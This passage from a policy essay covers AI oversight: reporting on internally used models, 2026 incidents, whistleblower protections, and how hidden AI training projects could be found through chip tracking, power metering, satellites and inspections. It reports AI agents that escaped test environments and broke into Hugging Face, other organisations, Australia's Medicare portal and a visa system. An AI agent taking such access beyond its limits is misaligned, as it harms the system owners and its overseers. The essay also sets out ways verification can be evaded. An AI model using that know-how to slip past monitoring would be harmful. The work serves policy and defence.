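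Companies would also report how much of the AI's work people examine. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code in one quarter and its engineers review 2,000 of them. If the agents make 40,000 changes the next quarter and the engineers still review 2,000, the share they review falls from 20% to 5%. The company could truthfully say in both quarters that people review its AI's work, so a regulator would learn far more from the percentage. But an engineer can approve a change without understanding it, so ARI would also ask whether reviewers have the time and information to judge what they approve, and whether they can step in before the company uses a change.

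Other proposals differ mainly in who would see the reports and whether a company would have to wait before using a model.

| Proposal | What it requires for internal models | Who would see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Abilities, uses, safety measures and governance | The public in summary; regulators and evaluators in detail | Every 90 days, or after a significant change if sooner |
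| ARI's August blueprint | Share of AI research done by AI, and how much of it people review | The federal government; the public gets summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Assessments of catastrophic risk | The public | Every quarter |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Risk assessments, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model helps build its successors | Independent evaluators and government, which could block unsafe models | Before training or internal use |

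Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes the bill's terms, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's plan. Only Amodei's plan would require a developer to finish its assessment before it starts using the model. A quarterly report could arrive nearly three months after a risky use began.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* opposes keeping most of this confidential. It generally recommends that companies publish information about automated research, so that outside scientists can use it, and reserve only particularly sensitive items for the government. ARI's quarterly figures would be commercially valuable, and a sudden rise could push rivals to speed up, so there is a good case for keeping the exact numbers confidential. That case is weaker for the annual totals, which ARI wants the government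 to publish.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Several incidents during internal testing in 2026 provide a rough check on these proposals. The delay before outsiders learn of an incident is the time the developer takes to notice it plus the time it then takes to disclose it. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident can shorten only the second.

| Event | Who discovered it | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned |
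|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from a test environment, May | A team inside OpenAI | Late May | By 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests, from April | Apparently Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An AI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | Apparently not the Australian government | By 10 September | The Australian government on 10 September, after 84 days |

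#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructs what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents had also attacked its own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

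OpenAI told the public the next day. Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour one would have required earlier disclosure, even if they had applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes a different gap in European law, where reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work.

A shared incident log would probably have helped more. If Hugging Face had posted technical traces of the attack on 16 July, and every developer had been required to compare them with its own records within a day, OpenAI might have recognised its agents by 17 July. Signed requests could have identified the agents even sooner, but only if the agents had kept signing while they were breaking their limits.

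An earlier warning would have helped more than a faster admission. OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the evaluation continued even after an alert in June. If OpenAI had been required to report such near misses within 15 days, a regulator would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. The regulator would still have had to understand the warning and act on it, which OpenAI did not do in time. An embedded evaluator who saw the June alert could have asked why the test was still running, while a yearly audit would probably have come too late.

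Audits also depend on what the developer lets the auditor examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excludes the warnings from May and June, which readers know about because OpenAI disclosed them.

#### Anthropic and Medicare

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's 30 July disclosure covered tests going back to April, so it may have disclosed some breaches more than three months after they happened. If Anthropic did not know about the earlier breaches, a reporting deadline would not have helped, because it would have started only when the company discovered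 them. An auditor who compared test logs with the list of systems the agents had permission to use could have found the breaches earlier.

The same uncertainty applies to the 84 days in the Medicare case. If the developer noticed in June, a 72-hour deadline could have removed nearly all the delay. But the incident might not have met the American definitions, which mostly require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A report would also have gone to an American state office, not to Australia. A duty to tell the owner of the affected system would fit this case better. If the developer did not notice, the portal's own logs were the best chance of early discovery, and with a signature its operators would have known whom to call.

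MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's task force on AI, cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reports. The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators have proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

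### What employees may reveal

Employees can know about an internal model or a failed test months before a regulator does. Confidentiality agreements usually forbid them to reveal non-public information they learn at work, even after they leave. They can still state opinions. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. But an engineer who named an unreleased model or described a test it had failed would probably break the agreement.

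Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was among those who refused. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported on it.

The law now overrides confidentiality agreements in some situations. Under SB 53, a developer cannot use a contract to stop staff who manage the risk of critical incidents from making reports that the act protects. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

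Federal trade secret law protects a wider group of people. Since 2016, anyone may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like SB 53, this rule does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower law, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

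Most of these protections depend on somebody having broken a law, but much of what worries people about internal AI is legal. An engineer who learned of OpenAI's June alert and saw the evaluation continuing, for example, would have had SB 53's special protection only if her job included managing such risks. Even then, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had violated the act or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so she would have struggled to show such a danger before the attack. The trade secret exception might not have helped her either, because a risky test may break no law.

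Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in a 2024 open letter, asking for a "right to warn" about risks that no law yet covers. ARI requests protections under the same name in *Our Priorities*. The group's blueprint would also let a whistleblower's report trigger a government examination, so officials could find the evidence themselves and the employee would not have to copy confidential files.

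Legal protection is also slow, and a dismissed employee may wait years for a court ruling. The dismissal of three safety employees at OpenAI may discourage others from reporting problems, whatever the reason for it. When a company limits sensitive projects to a few people, as security experts recommend, fewer employees could report a problem and it is easier to guess who did. In a rogue deployment, which METR considers plausible on a small scale, no employee would know there was anything to report.

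## Whether a state or company could hide a whole AI project

The people running a clandestine AI project are the ones hiding it, and they can choose staff who will keep quiet, so outsiders have to look for physical traces. A large project has to buy chips, draw electricity, get rid of heat and employ hundreds of people. How hard these traces are to hide depends mostly on the project's size.

### How large a hidden training run would be

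Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, the amount above which California's and New York's laws apply. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's widely used H100, but in practice achieves 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the project needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

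Better methods would reduce the computing power the project needs. If the compute needed for the same capability fell to a third each year, close to the halving every eight months in the estimate RAND cited, about 3,600 chips and 5 MW would be enough two years later. The run would then take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold in those laws.

A government that trained for a year instead of 90 days would need fewer chips. It would need about 8,000 chips and 11 MW of power at first, or 900 chips and just over 1 MW two years later.

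Running a finished or stolen model takes far less equipment than training one. If the weights fill four terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, 50 chips can hold a copy, and perhaps 60 leave enough memory to run it. They would draw less than 0.1 MW. One copy can do only a limited number of tasks at once, but a cyberattack may not require many.

| | Training now: 32,000 chips, 45 MW | Same capability in two years: 3,600 chips, 5 MW | Running a finished model: 60 chips, under 0.1 MW |
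|---|---|---|---|
| What a satellite sees | A large cooling plant, usually with generators and a substation | Cooling equipment that may resemble a hospital's or a large office's | Something like a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| What a power company sees | A heavy load that hardly varies between day and night, like a smelter's or a cryptocurrency mine's | A steady load, like those of many industrial customers | One of millions of business customers |
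| What a chip registry would have to notice | About 4,000 missing servers of eight chips each | About 450 missing servers | Eight missing servers |
| Cost of the chips at $30,000 each | About $960 million | About $110 million | About $2 million |

The descriptions of cooling and power are based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. According to the paper, data centres become much harder to recognise below about 10 MW. A 10 MW site can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it looks odd from above because it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket.

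### What outsiders can already see

Epoch AI's public database of data centres shows how much outsiders can learn without a spy agency. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 large American sites. By September 2026 the count had risen to 86, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The group estimates that by December the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

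Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers find data centres and estimate their power. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

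The researchers believe their power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but the method can produce large errors. They once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

None of these companies was trying to hide a building. Epoch's researchers rely on news reports, local permits and company statements, which a secret military project would avoid. They also say they may miss sites below 100 MW, which includes the 45 MW project in the example. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

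Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit mainly on one test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may do better than the software, but these sites weren't disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, although the upper end would be difficult.

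Hiding a facility creates traces of its own. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the biggest obstacle to training a large model on the seabed is the amount of hands-on maintenance required. A finished underwater site would be hard to find. The best time to detect such a project is during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and other countries can track the ships that lay power cables.

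#### A secret run in a known building

A company may be able to hide a training run in a building that is already publicly known. Epoch estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 147 MW, so the 45 MW run would use less than a third of one building's power. Epoch often can't tell which company is using a building, let alone which model the company is training there.

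Inspectors could meter the electricity and compare it with the work the company has declared. But on a 1,000 MW campus, a 5% margin of error in their meters and calculations could hide 50 MW, which would be enough to power the whole run.

A company would probably find it easier to hide an AI project at an existing site than at a new one, because a new site needs permits and power from a supplier the company doesn't control. A government can exempt its own project from permits and order the power company to keep quiet.

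### Counting chips instead of buildings

Inspectors could also track AI chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

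Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed under China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably identify many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for, and the example run needs 3% of that number.

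An unknown owner of AI chips isn't necessarily hiding anything, but smuggling can make even complete sales records misleading. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet smugglers have still got some through. If a company in a permitted country buys 450 servers and secretly resells them, the manufacturer's records show a lawful sale to a known customer. Satellite images wouldn't reveal the shipment, and a registry that recorded only sales would give the wrong location.

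A registry therefore needs physical checks. Suppose a country has 1.12 million registered chips, and inspectors pick some at random and ask to see them. If 32,000 have gone to a secret project, about 100 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Reaching the same chance takes about 940 checks if 3,600 have gone, and about 55,000 if only 60 have. A few missing chips might also just be broken or lost. The checks wouldn't detect chips that were never registered.

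### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that inspectors have to check both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses, in known or secret data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle accomplish both.

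| Layer | How it could expose a hidden project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission | Researchers have broken many such features, and companies might have to replace chips already in use |
| Network taps | Devices that read traffic between chips reveal undeclared work | Reading all the traffic would require redesigned hardware |
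| Power meters and other sensors | Known chips use more power than their declared work needs | A small run can hide in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the project in confidence | The project may employ a few carefully chosen people |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors notice inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

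Taps and sensors work only on chips that inspectors know about. To cover the others, Baker and colleagues would add chip tracking or sealed servers that block forbidden work.

The three technical layers aren't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. However, states may refuse that access because they fear spying.

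The other three layers need little new technology, and they become stronger as a project employs more people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95%. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. A government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chance could be much lower. It could fall further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

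Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, group ten methods by whose cooperation they need:

- **None from the suspected country.** Other governments can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence.
- **The suspected country's permission.** Inspectors can visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
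- **Agreed rules for chip design.** Chips can report their location or signal that somebody is using them in a forbidden way.

Each detection method has a known way around it, but evading one doesn't necessarily evade the others. A government that builds underground to avoid satellites still has to import chips or make them. One that buys through shell companies to confuse financial investigators still has to power the chips. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute that don't depend on another country's consent.

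### How likely detection would be

Any estimate of the chance of catching a hidden AI project is still largely guesswork, because many of the detection methods have not been built or properly tested. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That figure is a target rather than a success rate, and it concerns missing material, which is probably easier to notice than an undeclared facility.

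The most optimistic estimate for AI comes from Plan A, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, the plan's forecasters think the two countries could find 98.5% of existing AI chips from sales records and the size of the largest data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, say about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

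But even if China had only the 1.12 million chips in Epoch's count, 1.5% would be about 17,000, enough to complete the example run in about six months. The forecasters accept that a country might hide this many chips, but they calculate that it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage, so the agreement would have time to work.

That calculation is about whether a hidden project could catch up with much larger open ones, so it would offer little reassurance if the 17,000 chips could train a dangerous model this year. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

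A high chance of detection in one place may also be worth little if the chance is lower elsewhere. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret runs in declared data centres but only 40% of secret data centres, a government that wanted to hide a run would build a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system of checks by its weakest part.

### What a list of declared sites adds

Nuclear inspections begin with states declaring how much nuclear material they have and where it is; inspectors check these declarations and look for undeclared sites (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

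The same approach would make a search for large AI sites much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. If satellites find 1,000 and countries have declared 990, inspectors can concentrate on the other ten. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and many other buildings look much the same. Even a complete list would leave inspectors with far too many buildings to visit.

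Common standards would make the declarations easier to compare. If every chip had a hard-to-fake serial number, and manufacturers and data centres reported these numbers in the same format, a computer could find chips that a manufacturer had sold but nobody had declared.

Rivals could use the same list to choose targets for sabotage or missiles. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that a data centre's location is much less valuable to a rival than the models inside it. The largest sites are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. A list would reveal more about small sites, which inspectors also need the most help to find.

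The Cold War comparison may be too reassuring. War on the Rocks, a security website, notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. If one country thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent lead in AI, it has more reason to attack the sites on the list.

### Small and scattered projects

Sceptics argue that this effort is aimed at the wrong kind of project. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A government could divide the 45 MW run among 45 buildings, each with about 700 chips drawing 1 MW, and none would look unusual from above.

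Baker and colleagues reply that whistleblowers and chip tracking could still expose such a project. Dividing it among several buildings doesn't reduce the number of missing chips, and it usually involves more landlords, technicians and deliveries. If each building independently had a 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. But the buildings would all use the same disguise, so a method that missed one might miss them all. Baker and colleagues also suggest exempting people who own few chips, which a government could exploit by buying through dozens of small companies.

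The reply is weaker for small projects than for scattered ones. If the compute needed for the same capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, about 130 chips could match the example run after five years. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, countries can no longer rely on an agreement designed on the assumption that the other side will cheat. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They say that the world will eventually need defences against what smaller projects can do, and that monitoring the largest projects gives it time to prepare those defences.

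Keeping methods secret could extend that time. A hidden project benefits from a more efficient training method only if it invents, buys or steals it. A project with 900 chips and two-year-old methods can't train the model that the best-informed laboratory could train with the same chips. This gives even supporters of inspections a reason to protect algorithmic secrets.

Looking for hidden AI projects doesn't help once somebody has stolen a finished model. Baker and colleagues think network taps and security features in chips might eventually keep a model's weights on approved hardware and record every use. Their other layers of verification would probably miss a thief who needed only 60 chips and a few people.
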